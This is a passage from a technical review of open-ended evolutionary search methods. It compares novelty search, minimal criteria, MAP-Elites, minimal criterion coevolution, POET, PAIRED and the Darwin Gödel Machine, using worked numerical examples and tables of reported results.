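where $v_g$ is the fitness score at a chosen percentile of the current population, and $S$ controls how fast the threshold follows it. They used the median and set $S$ to 0.25. Swarms at or above the threshold are scored on novelty, and the rest get zero.

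Suppose the threshold starts at 0 and the median score stays at 0.4. The threshold rises to 0.1, then to 0.175, and reaches about 0.38 after ten generations. A swarm that consistently scores 0.3 passes at first but fails from the fifth generation on. By the tenth generation, nearly half the population may be failing.

At that point the criterion works much like truncation selection, since a swarm must do about as well as the better half to pass. The threshold never falls, so over a whole run it pushes the population towards higher fitness. It remains a minimal criterion only in that swarms above the threshold gain nothing from scoring higher.

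With all four behavioural features, the rising criterion reached significantly higher fitness than plain novelty search, and with the two simpler features it did about as well. According to Gomes and colleagues, it found the same broad range of behaviours in both cases but concentrated more on the successful ones. They based this on maps that combine all the runs, which do not separate diversity within a run from diversity between runs.

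They also tried ranking by a weighted sum of 75% novelty and 25% fitness. This had the same benefits as the rising criterion and covered a similar range of behaviours, so the criterion's pass-or-fail form was not essential. A ranking that includes fitness can preserve variety if it gives enough weight to novelty.

Maesani and colleagues tested a related method, in which the bounds for acceptance narrow during the search. Their comparison without the mechanism that favoured small families is one of the closest tests of acceptance against ranking. But acceptance had a modest advantage, and the tests used mathematical problems, which have no behaviour to diversify.

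### Houses for a simulated tenant

*Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (Charity, Rajesh and colleagues, 2020) counts new designs with and without a criterion. The program furnishes a one-room house with objects from a list of 70. A simulated person then lives there for 100 time steps and dies if food or energy runs out. If the person dies, the house scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the total level of six needs, such as hunger and hygiene, at the end of the simulation, as a share of the maximum.

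Charity and colleagues ran novelty search with no criterion, with a required score of 0.1 and with one of 0.2. They also ran a hill-climber, a simple form of fitness-based search that keeps one house and replaces it whenever a mutated copy scores higher. Each method had 20 runs of 100,000 houses.

| Method | Novel houses per run | Average score in the population | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
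| Novelty search | 181 | 0.033 | 0.56 |
| Novelty search, criterion 0.1 | 63 | 0.139 | 0.57 |
| Novelty search, criterion 0.2 | 62 | 0.162 | 0.57 |
| Hill-climber | not counted | not comparable | 0.63 |

Many of the 181 houses found without the criterion may be unliveable, so the two-thirds drop in variety with it may overstate the loss of useful variety. Scores cannot be negative, so if the average is 0.033, at most a third of the houses can score 0.1 or more. If the same is true of the archive of novel houses, no more than about 60 of the 181 would have met the lower criterion, which is about as many as the search with the criterion found. On this estimate, the criterion removed unliveable houses while leaving the number of liveable ones roughly unchanged.

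Doubling the required score in SimSim made almost no difference, whereas each increase in strictness in Chromaria changed the diversity of colours. The two SimSim thresholds may be too close together to show an effect. Both are well below the best scores, and a house that keeps its tenant alive may often pass either one.

SimSim's algorithm is also closer to drift than its name suggests. It picks parents at random, half from the archive and half from the current population. A house enters the archive if it differs enough from those already there, so novelty is a pass-or-fail test here too. But houses are never removed from the archive, and taking half the parents from it keeps returning the search to unusual houses that a population drifting without an archive would gradually lose.

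The hill-climber found the best houses, which suggests that this problem is not deceptive. Its separate runs produced similar designs. In half of the 20 final houses, a coffee maker replaced the bed, because it restores more energy and relieves hunger. Table football or table tennis appeared in 70% of the houses. This fits the prediction from population genetics that selection makes runs converge when one kind of design scores best.

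### Ranking within niches

Ranking candidates need not destroy variety, since quality-diversity algorithms rank candidates and still maintain it. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) define the aim as finding the best possible candidate in each niche that the designer has marked out in the behaviour space.

The best-known example is MAP-Elites. Its basic version works as follows:

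1. The program divides the behaviour space into a grid and keeps at most one candidate in each cell.
2. It picks a parent at random from the occupied cells and makes a mutated copy.
3. It tests the copy and finds the cell that matches its behaviour.
4. If the cell is empty, the copy moves in. If it is occupied, the copy replaces the occupant only if it scores higher.

If each cell stands for a combination of a robot's height and number of legs, a slow six-legged robot keeps its cell however fast the two-legged robots become, and it is as likely as they are to be the next parent. Only a faster six-legged robot of the same height can replace it. Variety can grow but never shrink, because an occupied cell never becomes empty.

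MAP-Elites shares more with minimal criteria than its name suggests. It doesn't rank parents, and once a candidate is in the grid, its score doesn't affect its chances of reproducing. A new candidate must pass a threshold to enter a filled cell, but each cell has its own threshold, which rises with every improvement. Empty cells have none. An older method, novelty search with local competition, ranks candidates on novelty and on how well they perform compared with others that behave similarly. In its first demonstration, it produced a varied collection of walking creatures in a single run.

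Pugh, Soros and Stanley think the problem is comparison across the whole population, because any preference for the best performers overall draws the search towards one part of the space. The weighted sum in the swarm experiments is a partial counterexample, since it included such a preference and the search still covered a broad range. But novelty made up three quarters of the score, and the behaviour space was fairly small.

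*Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025) gives an example of how global comparison can narrow a population. In its simulations, robots' bodies evolve while the robots learn to move over flat ground. When all the bodies competed with each other, fast learners such as cheetah-like bodies took over. The paper's method, LOKI, divides the designs into 40 clusters, and its population was more spread out than those of the two other methods that involve learning.

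Local ranking and novelty can also be combined with other goals, but the gains may be small if the system already keeps its population diverse. Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, evolved patterns in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. They compared two versions of a quality-diversity algorithm, which already preserved variety. One ranked patterns only by stability, and the other also ranked them by distinctiveness and by how sparsely populated their part of the space was. Over 50 trials each, the added goals raised the variance of the final collection by 0.91%, a statistically significant difference.

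### What recent random baselines measure

Some comparisons from 2025 and 2026 include a random baseline, but "random" can mean several things. In the robot-body study, a baseline called Random was slightly more spread out than LOKI. In *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026), which produces test problems for optimisation software, novelty search covered more of the space than random generation. Neither result applies directly to drift, because independently generated designs share no ancestors, whereas a drifting population consists of relatives and tends to cluster.

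A comparison with baselines may also measure something that has little to do with diversity. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) includes random search, fixed constraints, novelty search and MAP-Elites among its baselines, but its main result is about how often evolution remains active.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) compares random choice of parents with the selection rules of HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA, three systems that improve AI agents by choosing an existing agent and modifying it. The experiment had four pools of four parents, with three modified copies made of each parent, 48 in total. In every pool, the parent with the highest test score was not the one whose copies improved most on average. A random choice would pick the parent whose copies improved most 25% of the time, and the systems' own rules did worse than that in at least some comparisons.

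This supports the argument that a score is a poor guide to what a design can lead to. However, part of the effect is expected, because a low-scoring agent has more room to improve. The copies that improve most may still be worse than those of the best parent. The study had only 16 parents and did not measure diversity, so it gives a reason to doubt rankings but not to expect more variety from random selection.

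The benefit of rewarding novelty has held up better in recent work. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tests populations of agents on control tasks that change partway through. In two of the tasks, members of a population selected for reward and novelty chose different actions in 33% to 45% of test situations, compared with 14% to 39% for the same evolutionary algorithm without novelty and 1% to 12% for a method that trains a population by reinforcement learning. Adding novelty also improved the best agent's total reward in four of seven settings and made no significant difference in the other three.

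The table below lists the main comparisons. None of them measures whether drift under a fixed criterion produces more varied agents than fitness-based search does, which is the comparison most needed to assess the claim about drift.

| Study | Selection rules compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and Stanley, 2010 | fitness, novelty, criterion plus novelty | tasks solved | criterion plus novelty did best |
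| Lehman and Stanley, 2011 | fitness, novelty, random | hard mazes solved, out of 40 | 3, 39 and 4 |
| Gomes and colleagues, gathering task | fitness, novelty | share of swarms in two groups that did not gather | 40% and 10% |
| Gomes and colleagues, charging task | novelty, rising criterion plus novelty, weighted sum | fitness and range of behaviours | similar range; the last two scored higher with four features |
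| Maesani and colleagues, without family mechanism | narrowing bounds, ranking | distinct solutions on ten problems | bounds ahead on four, about equal on the rest |
| Doncieux and colleagues | fitness, novelty, random | outcomes that mutants can reach | novelty highest, except on the simplest problem |
| Charity and colleagues | novelty, criterion plus novelty | novel houses per run | 181 and about 62, but the criterion raised average quality |
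| *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* | competition within clusters, global competition, random baseline | spread of robot designs | random highest, clusters close behind |
| Lorantos and Spector | ranking on stability, ranking on three goals | variance of patterns | 0.91% higher with three goals |
| *Beneath the Surface* | three systems' own rules, random parent | finding the parent whose copies improve most | own rules sometimes worse than random |
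| *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* | reward, reward plus novelty | disagreement between agents in two tasks | 14–39% and 33–45% |

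## Two populations that set each other's criterion

In the experiments so far, a researcher decided what a candidate had to do to pass. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) instead had two evolving populations supply each other's criterion, one of mazes and one of agents that tried to get through them. An agent could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one agent solved it.

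In a single run, Brant and Stanley's system produced a wide range of maze layouts and of successful routes through them. The system does not rank the agents that meet its criterion, but other parts of it could also have produced this variety, so the result is weaker evidence for dropping ranking than it appears.

### How the two populations interact

A program can apply the rule with two queues like the one in Chromaria:

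1. It starts with a few mazes and agents that already meet the criterion. Someone has to find these first, for example by running novelty search on an easy maze.
2. The maze at the front of its queue has one mutated child and goes to the back.
3. The program runs the agents through the new maze. If any of them reaches the exit, the maze joins the queue. If none does, the program discards it.
4. The agent at the front of the other queue also has one mutated child, which joins the queue if it solves any of the mazes.
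5. When a queue exceeds its capacity, the oldest member leaves.

Suppose mazes can contain left turns (L), right turns (R) and dead ends (D), and an agent solves a maze if it can cope with everything in it. Each queue has room for two. The run starts with one maze that has only left turns and one agent that can only turn left.

| Round | New maze | New agent | Mazes afterwards | Agents afterwards |
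|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LR, fails | LR, passes | L | L, LR |
| 2 | LR, passes | no skills, fails | L, LR | L, LR |
| 3 | R, passes | R, passes | LR, R | LR, R |
| 4 | LRD, fails | LRD, passes | LR, R | R, LRD |

In round 1, an agent gains the ability to turn right before any maze requires it. The agent passes because it can still solve the old maze. Because of this agent, a maze of the kind that failed in round 1 passes in round 2. By the end of round 4, an agent can cope with dead ends, so a maze that contains them could now join.

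A ranking by the number of mazes solved would not have penalised the new skill in round 1 either, since both agents solved the only maze. The two rules differ in round 3, when the new agent solves one of the two mazes and its parent solves both. A ranking would favour the parent, but under the minimal criterion they count equally, and the oldest agent is removed.

### What the method does without

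Most coevolutionary algorithms also lack a fixed measure of success. According to *Coevolutionary Principles*, they select individuals by combining the outcomes of many interactions. An agent that solves nine mazes out of ten might then have nine times as many offspring as an agent that solves one. In minimal criterion coevolution, an individual needs only one success to be eligible to reproduce.

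Letting the two populations set each other's criterion also avoids the need to describe behaviour. The choice of description strongly affected how often novelty search solved the hard maze, but here the program only checks whether an agent reached the exit. The designer still has to decide how to represent and mutate mazes, and these choices affect which mazes can appear.

In minimal criterion coevolution, the mazes and agents cooperate more than they compete, because an agent solving a maze qualifies both to reproduce. An impossible maze therefore has no offspring. If selection instead favored mazes that agents couldn't solve, mazes would tend to become impossible.

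This also avoids a common problem in competitive coevolution. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* describes games in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so a population may keep improving against its current opponents while cycling through the same strategies. Mazes and agents are not rewarded for beating each other, so they lack this pressure to cycle. They can still return to old designs by chance because no archive discourages it.

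### Mazes with no maximum size

The mazes of 2017 had a fixed size, which limited how complex they could become. Brant and Stanley's *Benchmarking Open-Endedness in Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2019) introduced a new maze encoding that lets mazes expand indefinitely. The mazes kept growing and agents kept solving them, which Brant and Stanley describe as the first result of its kind. They propose the task as a benchmark for other open-ended algorithms because it takes little compute.

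Larger mazes alone would not be strong evidence of open-endedness, because drift can also make mazes grow. Suppose each mutation is equally likely to add or remove one unit of size, and every maze reproduces unless it is already at the minimum and would shrink further. This is Gould's argument about complexity again. After $t$ generations, the mazes' average size above the minimum is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2t}{\pi}},$$

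or 80 units after 10,000 generations. If mutations add more than they remove, growth is faster still. The more informative part of the 2019 result is that agents kept up. Without a criterion, mazes could have grown far beyond anything an agent could solve.

Agents should find it harder to keep up as mazes grow. Suppose each turn has a 1% chance of defeating all the agents. A maze with 10 turns then has a 90% chance of being solved, one with 100 turns a 37% chance, and one with 500 turns less than a 1% chance. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn, 2018) argues more generally that if the pressure towards complexity weakens as complexity rises, growth eventually stops, however strong the pressure was at first. Mazes can therefore keep growing only if agents become more reliable, or varied enough that at least one can usually solve each new maze.

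### The pull towards easy mazes

The criterion slightly favours easy mazes over hard ones, through the same hidden selection that favours robust designs on neutral networks. Suppose 90% of an easy maze's children are solvable, compared with 30% of a hard maze's. Both mazes reproduce equally often, but the easy one has three times as many solvable children. If the children inherit these rates, the ratio of easy to hard mazes roughly triples each generation. After five generations, one easy maze among 100 hard ones could have more descendants than all the others combined.

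Agents face a similar pull. One easy maze qualifies every agent that can solve it, so agents don't need to learn anything else. New skills can spread by drift, but mutations can also destroy them without penalty.

New mazes may counteract this by making the agents' criterion less strict. If a mutated agent has an independent 5% chance of solving each maze, it has a 40% chance of solving at least one of 10 mazes and a 92% chance with 50. If all 50 mazes are nearly identical, the chance stays close to 5%. Variety in one population therefore allows more variety in the other, and a loss of variety in one could reduce it in both. Soros and colleagues warn that strictness is especially easy to overlook when a world's criterion is implicit. Minimal criterion coevolution has an explicit criterion, but its strictness changes as the populations evolve.

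### Limiting how many agents a maze can support

Minimal criterion coevolution originally protected diversity through speciation, the grouping of similar genomes that NEAT also uses. Brant and Stanley considered this unnatural because the program has to compare genomes explicitly. In *Diversity Preservation in Minimal Criterion Coevolution through Resource Limitation* (2020), they replaced it with a limit on how many agents can meet their criterion by solving the same maze.

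Suppose each maze can qualify at most five agents. Once five agents have qualified by solving a certain maze, another agent that can solve only that maze fails, but an agent that can solve a maze still below the limit passes. Without the limit, a single maze could support a population of 100 agents. With it, the population needs at least 20 mazes.

Brant and Stanley found that this kept both the mazes and the agents more diverse than speciation did, and made evolution faster. They attribute the speed to individuals being forced into new niches. The greater variety of mazes may be an indirect effect, since more varied agents can solve a wider range of mazes.

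The limit works like the niches in Lehman and Stanley's abstract models, where evolvability would stop rising once every niche was full. Here each new maze makes room for more agents, so being different can remain an advantage as long as new mazes keep appearing.

This protection has a weakness, because the program counts mazes without checking how different they are. A new maze that differs from an old one only by a slightly moved wall still provides five more places. Twenty near-copies of an easy maze could support 100 near-copies of one agent. The higher diversity in the experiment suggests this was not the main outcome there, but it could be a problem in a task where mutations usually have little effect.

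### What produces the variety

Several parts of the system could contribute to its diversity. The criterion removes mazes that no agent can solve and agents that solve none. Treating all passing candidates alike prevents any of them from taking over just because it scores best. Coevolution keeps changing the ways agents can qualify. Speciation or the resource limit makes it harder for one type to crowd out the rest.

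The 2020 comparison shows that the resource limit preserves diversity better than speciation, but it doesn't show how much diversity would remain without either. Both versions combine a criterion with active spreading. The closest test of drift under a criterion would remove the resource limit and speciation and change nothing else. Even then, the criterion would not be fixed, because each population would keep changing what the other had to do.

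Population genetics gives a rough prediction for such a run. Suppose every parent's children pass at the same rate $p$, and each queue holds $N$ members. A parent gets about $1/p$ turns before it leaves, so it has one successful child on average, with a variance of $1-p$. The chance that two members share a parent is then $(1-p)/N$ per generation, compared with $1/N$ when parents are chosen at random. The trait variance within a run levels off at

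$$V = \frac{N V_m}{1-p}.$$

With 100 agents and the earlier mutation variance of 0.01, the result is 2 if half of the children pass and 1.1 if a tenth pass, compared with 1 for randomly chosen parents. Taking turns therefore preserves somewhat more variety, but unless nearly all children pass, the agents in the population remain fairly close relatives. Independent runs would still move apart.

Such a population could still produce many kinds of maze over a whole run. The broad range that Brant and Stanley reported from a single run in 2017 could therefore have built up over time, and doesn't by itself show that the population was equally varied at any one moment.

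A technique for training neural networks helps show why a criterion alone may not spread a population. Guttenberg and colleagues describe it as similar to Lehman and Stanley's minimal criterion method. A network normally learns by reducing the error between its output and a target. With a minimum-over-set loss, it produces several outputs for the same input, using random noise $\eta$ to vary them, and only the best one counts:

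$$\tilde{L} = \min_{\eta} L\bigl(N(x,\eta),y\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the target, $N$ the network and $L$ the usual error. Suppose the target for one input is 0 half the time and 10 the other half. A network that minimizes its average squared error with a single output will output 5, which is never correct. If it can make several attempts, it does better when some are near 0 and others near 10.

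The outputs spread out because the network needs to cover both targets. An agent in minimal criterion coevolution needs to solve only one maze, so all the agents may solve the same one. With the resource limit, the population as a whole has to solve many mazes, which makes the problem more like the network's. Guttenberg and colleagues add that their technique works poorly when outputs have very many dimensions, because a random attempt is then unlikely to land near the target.

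### Robots, art and artificial ecosystems

Brant later applied minimal criterion coevolution to robots, with bodies in one population and controllers in the other. The bodies became increasingly complex, and the controllers learned to move them. Locomotion has no natural equivalent of a maze's exit, so the designer has to decide how much movement is enough. A low threshold might let through bodies that barely move.

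*Minimal criterion artist collective* (2022) uses two interacting populations to generate images and music. The system needs no examples of existing art, so the results depend heavily on the medium that the designer gives it. A simple criterion may be enough if almost everything the medium can produce looks attractive, but the criterion has to filter out more if most of it looks like noise.

POET builds on minimal criterion coevolution, among other methods. The idea has also spread to artificial ecosystems. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) credits Brant and Stanley for its rule of reproduction.

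### Coevolution that keeps the ranking

Brant and Stanley did not compare their method with fitness-based search, so we can't tell from their results how much variety comes from dropping the ranking. A useful comparison would keep the mazes, mutations and resource limit the same, but give more offspring to agents that solve more mazes. If this version produced as much variety, the variety would have to come from something other than equal treatment.

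Coevolution can greatly improve results on its own. In an earlier study, Pagie and Mitchell compared ordinary evolution with a version in which the training cases evolved alongside the strategies for solving them. Coevolution produced high-quality strategies in 86 of 100 runs, and ordinary evolution in only 2. These figures measure success rather than diversity, but they are a reason not to credit the minimal criterion with everything a coevolving system achieves.

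Sharing a limited resource may matter even more than coevolution. Other experiments with cellular automata (grids of cells that update by local rules) combined coevolution with a scheme that gave more credit for solving problems few others could solve. The improvement depended largely on this credit sharing. Like Brant and Stanley's resource limit, the scheme rewards individuals for doing what others cannot.

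Another approach keeps the scores but evolves the scoring rule. The SAFE algorithm has one population of candidate solutions and another of objective functions, and it successfully evolved both in a robot maze. Omelianenko, Doroshenko and Rodin apply this idea to mazes with misleading dead ends. The approach addresses deception while still ranking solutions, but someone has to decide how to select the objective functions.

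A more recent system is Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites, or GAME. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, used it to evolve two teams for a battle game. A team's score is the percentage of the other side's health that it destroys. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It picks 100 random Blue teams as opponents.
2. It evolves Red teams over 100,000 fights, keeping up to 25 teams with different behaviours for each opponent. To judge how different two teams are, an image model compares frames from videos of their fights.
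3. A Red team can earn a place by behaving differently enough from those already kept, or by scoring higher than a team that behaves similarly.
4. The program sorts the surviving Red teams into 100 groups by behaviour, and the best team in each becomes an opponent for the next generation of Blue teams.
5. The two sides alternate in this way for 20 generations.

GAME therefore preserves variety while still ranking similar teams. Anne and colleagues compared it with versions missing some of its parts, running each version three times. A version that selected only for quality was one of the two worst performers. One that selected only for diversity performed about as well as most of the others, and its teams were among those that grew the most. In this game, dropping selection for diversity did more harm than dropping selection for quality.

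That result doesn't favour drift, because the diversity-only version still selected for being different. But Anne and colleagues also found that keeping neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm, preserved stepping stones that seemed necessary for the best performance. So some drift was useful even in a system that ranked its candidates.

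## Threshold filters in reinforcement learning and language-model agents

GAME uses evolution throughout to improve its teams. Other systems get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In these systems, an outer loop proposes new tasks or designs and accepts or rejects them, while an inner loop trains agents on the accepted ones. This makes the claim about drift harder to test, because the variety may come from the filter, the training, or other mechanisms the developers added.

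### How POET admits a level

POET's levels are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. A short list of numbers sets each course's stump height, gap width, step size, number of steps and ground roughness. Each level has its own agent, which earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A level counts as solved when the agent reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

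According to *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, new levels enter the population as follows:

1. A level can become a parent once its agent scores at least 200 on it.
2. The program picks parents at random from these levels and mutates them until it has 512 children. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's agent.
3. The program discards every child on which this copy scores below 50 or above 300.
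4. It ranks the remaining children by novelty, calculated as in novelty search (with $k = 5$) but from the levels' lists of numbers.
5. Starting with the most novel child, it tries out the population's other agents on the level, both as they are and after one step of training. The best performer becomes the child's agent.
6. It checks the bounds again, because a better agent may show that the level is too easy. Children that still pass join the population, up to a fixed number per round.
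7. If the population is now too large, the oldest levels leave.

The lower bound is far below the 230 points needed to solve a level, so POET can admit levels that no agent can solve yet, and agents can then train on them. Minimal criterion coevolution would reject these levels, so POET's developers argue that difficulty in that method can rise only through drift.

Parents are picked at random, as in drift under a criterion, but the novelty ranking in step 4 actively spreads the levels out. The main experiment had room for only 20 levels. If a tenth of the 512 children passed the bounds, there would be 51 candidates, and novelty would decide which of them got in. One passage in the paper describes the lowest-scoring children entering first. That order would favour the hardest levels instead, but it would still rank the children rather than admit them at random.

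### What POET's controls show

POET's copying of agents between levels, called transfer, can free an agent from a poor habit. In one run, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. POET copied it to a new level with small stumps, where the copy eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied this upright walker back to the flat level. After 3,000 more iterations there, it scored 349, while a crouching walker with the same amount of training scored 309.

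In each of three runs, POET attempted about 19,000 such transfers, and about half succeeded. When the developers switched transfer off in three other runs, POET solved none of the hardest class of levels, which combine wide gaps, high stumps and very rough ground. The levels it created and solved also covered significantly less of the space of possible levels.

This directly tests what produces variety, and the component that mattered was transfer, which ranks agents by reward on each level and gives the level to the top one. As in MAP-Elites, competition within each niche didn't stop the whole collection from spreading, and here the competition helped it spread.

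The other controls test whether POET's indirect route is necessary. The developers took three levels that POET had solved and trained new agents on them from scratch, five times each. The best scores were low (17.9, 39.6 and 13.6) because the agents learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling. In a second control, agents trained on gradually harder courses leading to POET's levels, with as much training as POET had used. They often reached the easiest class of target but fell well short of the others.

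These results support the argument for stepping stones, although the comparison starts from levels that POET had already solved, which favours POET. They show little about the filter, because no control removed the score bounds or replaced the novelty ranking with a random choice. It is therefore unclear how varied the levels would have been under the criterion alone.

### Recognising a new kind of level

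POET measures novelty by comparing the lists of numbers that describe levels, but two levels with different numbers may still require the same skill. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this measure with one based on how well agents perform. The program runs every current and past agent on a level, limits extremely low and high scores, ranks the agents and rescales the ranks to between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two levels is the straight-line distance between their lists of rescaled ranks.

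Suppose there are five agents, and agent E walks with one leg raised. This wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

| Level | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Gentle slope | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| High stumps | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

On the slope, only A and B swap places, so its distance from flat ground is 0.35. On the stumps, E moves from last to first, which gives a distance of 1.12. A level therefore counts as new to the extent that it changes the agents' ranking. The measure works only if the agents differ, since identical walkers could not be ranked against each other.

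On the original type of course, the new measure produced levels as diverse and difficult as the old one did, but took 82% more training steps. Wang and colleagues also made transfer stricter. An incoming agent must now beat the best of the current agent's five latest scores, both before and after a step of training. This change alone cut computation by about 20% without reducing diversity.

Enhanced POET also lets a small neural network draw the ground, so a course can take almost any shape. The paper measures progress by counting the levels that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far and that the system later solved. This count is a form of coverage over time. It levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET, but in Enhanced POET it was still rising at 60,000, only slightly more slowly than at the start.

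Wang and colleagues attribute the original system's stall to its limited set of obstacle types. The systems they compared differed in both algorithm and type of course, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Their explanation is plausible, though, because no method of selecting levels can keep finding new ones once the space of possible levels is exhausted.

Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that such a system is merely "a kind of meandering walk through problem space", and point out that its agents learn to cross jagged ground and to brace for landing after a long fall. That is good evidence that the agents aren't wandering aimlessly, but the skills came from training for reward.

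### When nothing lands between the bounds

Fixed bounds work only if mutation keeps producing levels that fall between them. When Dharna and colleagues rebuilt POET in Watts, they found two ways mutation can fail to produce such levels.

In the first case, the walker was deterministic, meaning it always responded to the same situation with the same action. It soon scored above the upper bound on flat ground but struggled to reach the lower bound on courses with obstacles. POET then stopped adding the difficult levels it would normally add. If the walker scores 320 on flat ground and 40 on the same ground with low stumps, for example, one mutation takes a level from too easy to too hard, so no child level qualifies. Training walkers that choose their actions partly at random restored the expected behaviour.

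The second case was a maze, where an agent that reaches the exit at time step $M$ earns

$$R = 1 - \frac{M}{500},$$

and an agent that never reaches it earns nothing. Dharna and colleagues set the bounds at 0.1 and 0.9, so a new maze qualified only if the agent got out after between 50 and 450 steps. Over 10,000 loops, only about one attempt at reproduction in 800 succeeded. Nearly all the rejected mazes were too hard.

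POET can recognise a course that the walker has half mastered, because its reward measures how far it got. The maze's reward doesn't allow this, since it is zero for both a near miss and a hopeless failure. PINSKY, a version of POET for games of this kind, avoids the problem by checking only that a level has a solution.

POET's criterion is based on the task reward, so the bounds of 50 and 300 are useful only because someone designed a reward that rises gradually as a walker improves.

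### From a threshold to regret

DeepMind's XLand, a large collection of simulated games, also filters candidate tasks by a minimum standard. Dharna and colleagues compare its filter with POET's but note that XLand's uses results from several agents. DeepMind used the system to train a single agent that could play 37 games it had never seen.

PAIRED also compares agents, but turns the filter into a quantity to maximise. One neural network builds mazes, and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The builder and the antagonist are on the same side. Where POET requires $MC_{min} \le R(\theta_{parent}, E_{child}) \le MC_{max}$, Dharna and colleagues write PAIRED's rule as

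$$MC = R(\theta_A, E_{\theta_A}) - R(\theta_P, E_{\theta_A}).$$

Here, $\theta_A$ stands for the builder and the antagonist together, $\theta_P$ for the protagonist, and $E_{\theta_A}$ for the maze. Regret is the difference between the two rewards. The builder and the antagonist learn to increase it, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

The following example uses bounds of 0.1 and 0.9 and applies them to the protagonist's score.

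| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Threshold | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.95 | 0.95 | fails, too easy | 0 |
| Sealed exit | 0 | 0 | fails, too hard | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.8 | 0.7 | passes | 0.1 |
| Long detour | 0.7 | 0.2 | passes | 0.5 |

Both rules reject the first two mazes. The threshold treats the detours alike, whereas regret rewards the builder five times as much for the long one. Dharna and colleagues observe that a yes-or-no test gives the search hardly any information about which way to move, while the builder can use regret to decide how to change its mazes. They also call this use of regret antithetical to the original idea of a minimal criterion. PAIRED searches for mazes by fitness, and a maze's fitness changes as the agents learn.

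Maximising a quantity doesn't guarantee a minimum standard. In the original PAIRED, the builder has to place a fixed sequence of objects. Dharna and colleagues let it decide whether to place anything at all. They say that if training reaches an equilibrium, the builder produces a blank level with no goal, agent or walls. Everyone scores zero there, so regret is also zero, and a lower bound of 0.1 would have excluded the level.

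### An outer loop that ranks

*DARLEI* (Nair, Shafiee and Wong, 2023) combines reinforcement learning with fitness-based search instead of a threshold filter. Simulated bodies with up to ten limbs learn to cross flat ground. The program then repeatedly draws four of them at random and makes a mutated copy of the one that earned the most reward. It eventually removes the oldest bodies, whatever their score, much as Chromaria's queue does.

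DARLEI's runs lasted at most ten generations, yet all the final agents descended from two of the original bodies, and many had converged on roughly humanoid shapes. Drift also eliminates lineages, so this result should be compared with a population whose parents are chosen at random. In a Wright-Fisher population of 100, about 16 of the founders would still have descendants after ten generations. One of DARLEI's set-ups started with 100 bodies and added only 50 per generation, so drift should have preserved even more of the founding lineages.

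The tournaments therefore seem to have narrowed the population much more than chance would have. Nair and colleagues did not run a version with randomly chosen parents, and they suspect that the reward function and the single flat task also pushed the bodies towards one shape. POET's agents also compete for reward, but separately on each level.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some language-model systems apply a threshold to programs instead of levels. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents, which are programs that give a language model tools to read, write and run code. The language model stays fixed. In each iteration, another model analyzes a task that the chosen agent failed and proposes an improvement, which the agent implements by rewriting its own code.

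A new agent enters a permanent archive if it compiles and can still edit code, regardless of its test score. In the run on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, about 51% of the 80 new agents met these conditions.

Scores matter when the program chooses which agent to modify next. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of the test problems and already has $n_i$ children that can edit code, its weight is

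$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

Its chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Only agents with a perfect score are ineligible. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Problems solved | Working children | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

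Agent A performs best but has already been chosen as a parent several times, so B is now the most likely parent, and C keeps a small chance. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it depends only on how many children an agent has, not on what the agent does. It spreads effort across lineages, but two lineages may contain much the same tools.

POET picks parents at random and ranks their children for admission. The Darwin Gödel Machine does the reverse, admitting children by a pass-or-fail test and then ranking them as potential parents. Because both use a ranking, neither is an example of pure drift under a criterion.

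Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The table also includes scores on Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages.

| Version | Agent modified next | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | none | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | weighted choice from the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | always the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
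| Without self-improvement | weighted choice, but the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Without open-ended exploration | always the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The comparison with the greedy version is evidence against always following the best score. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, from iterations 4 and 56, did worse than their parents, so a greedy search would probably have abandoned that lineage.

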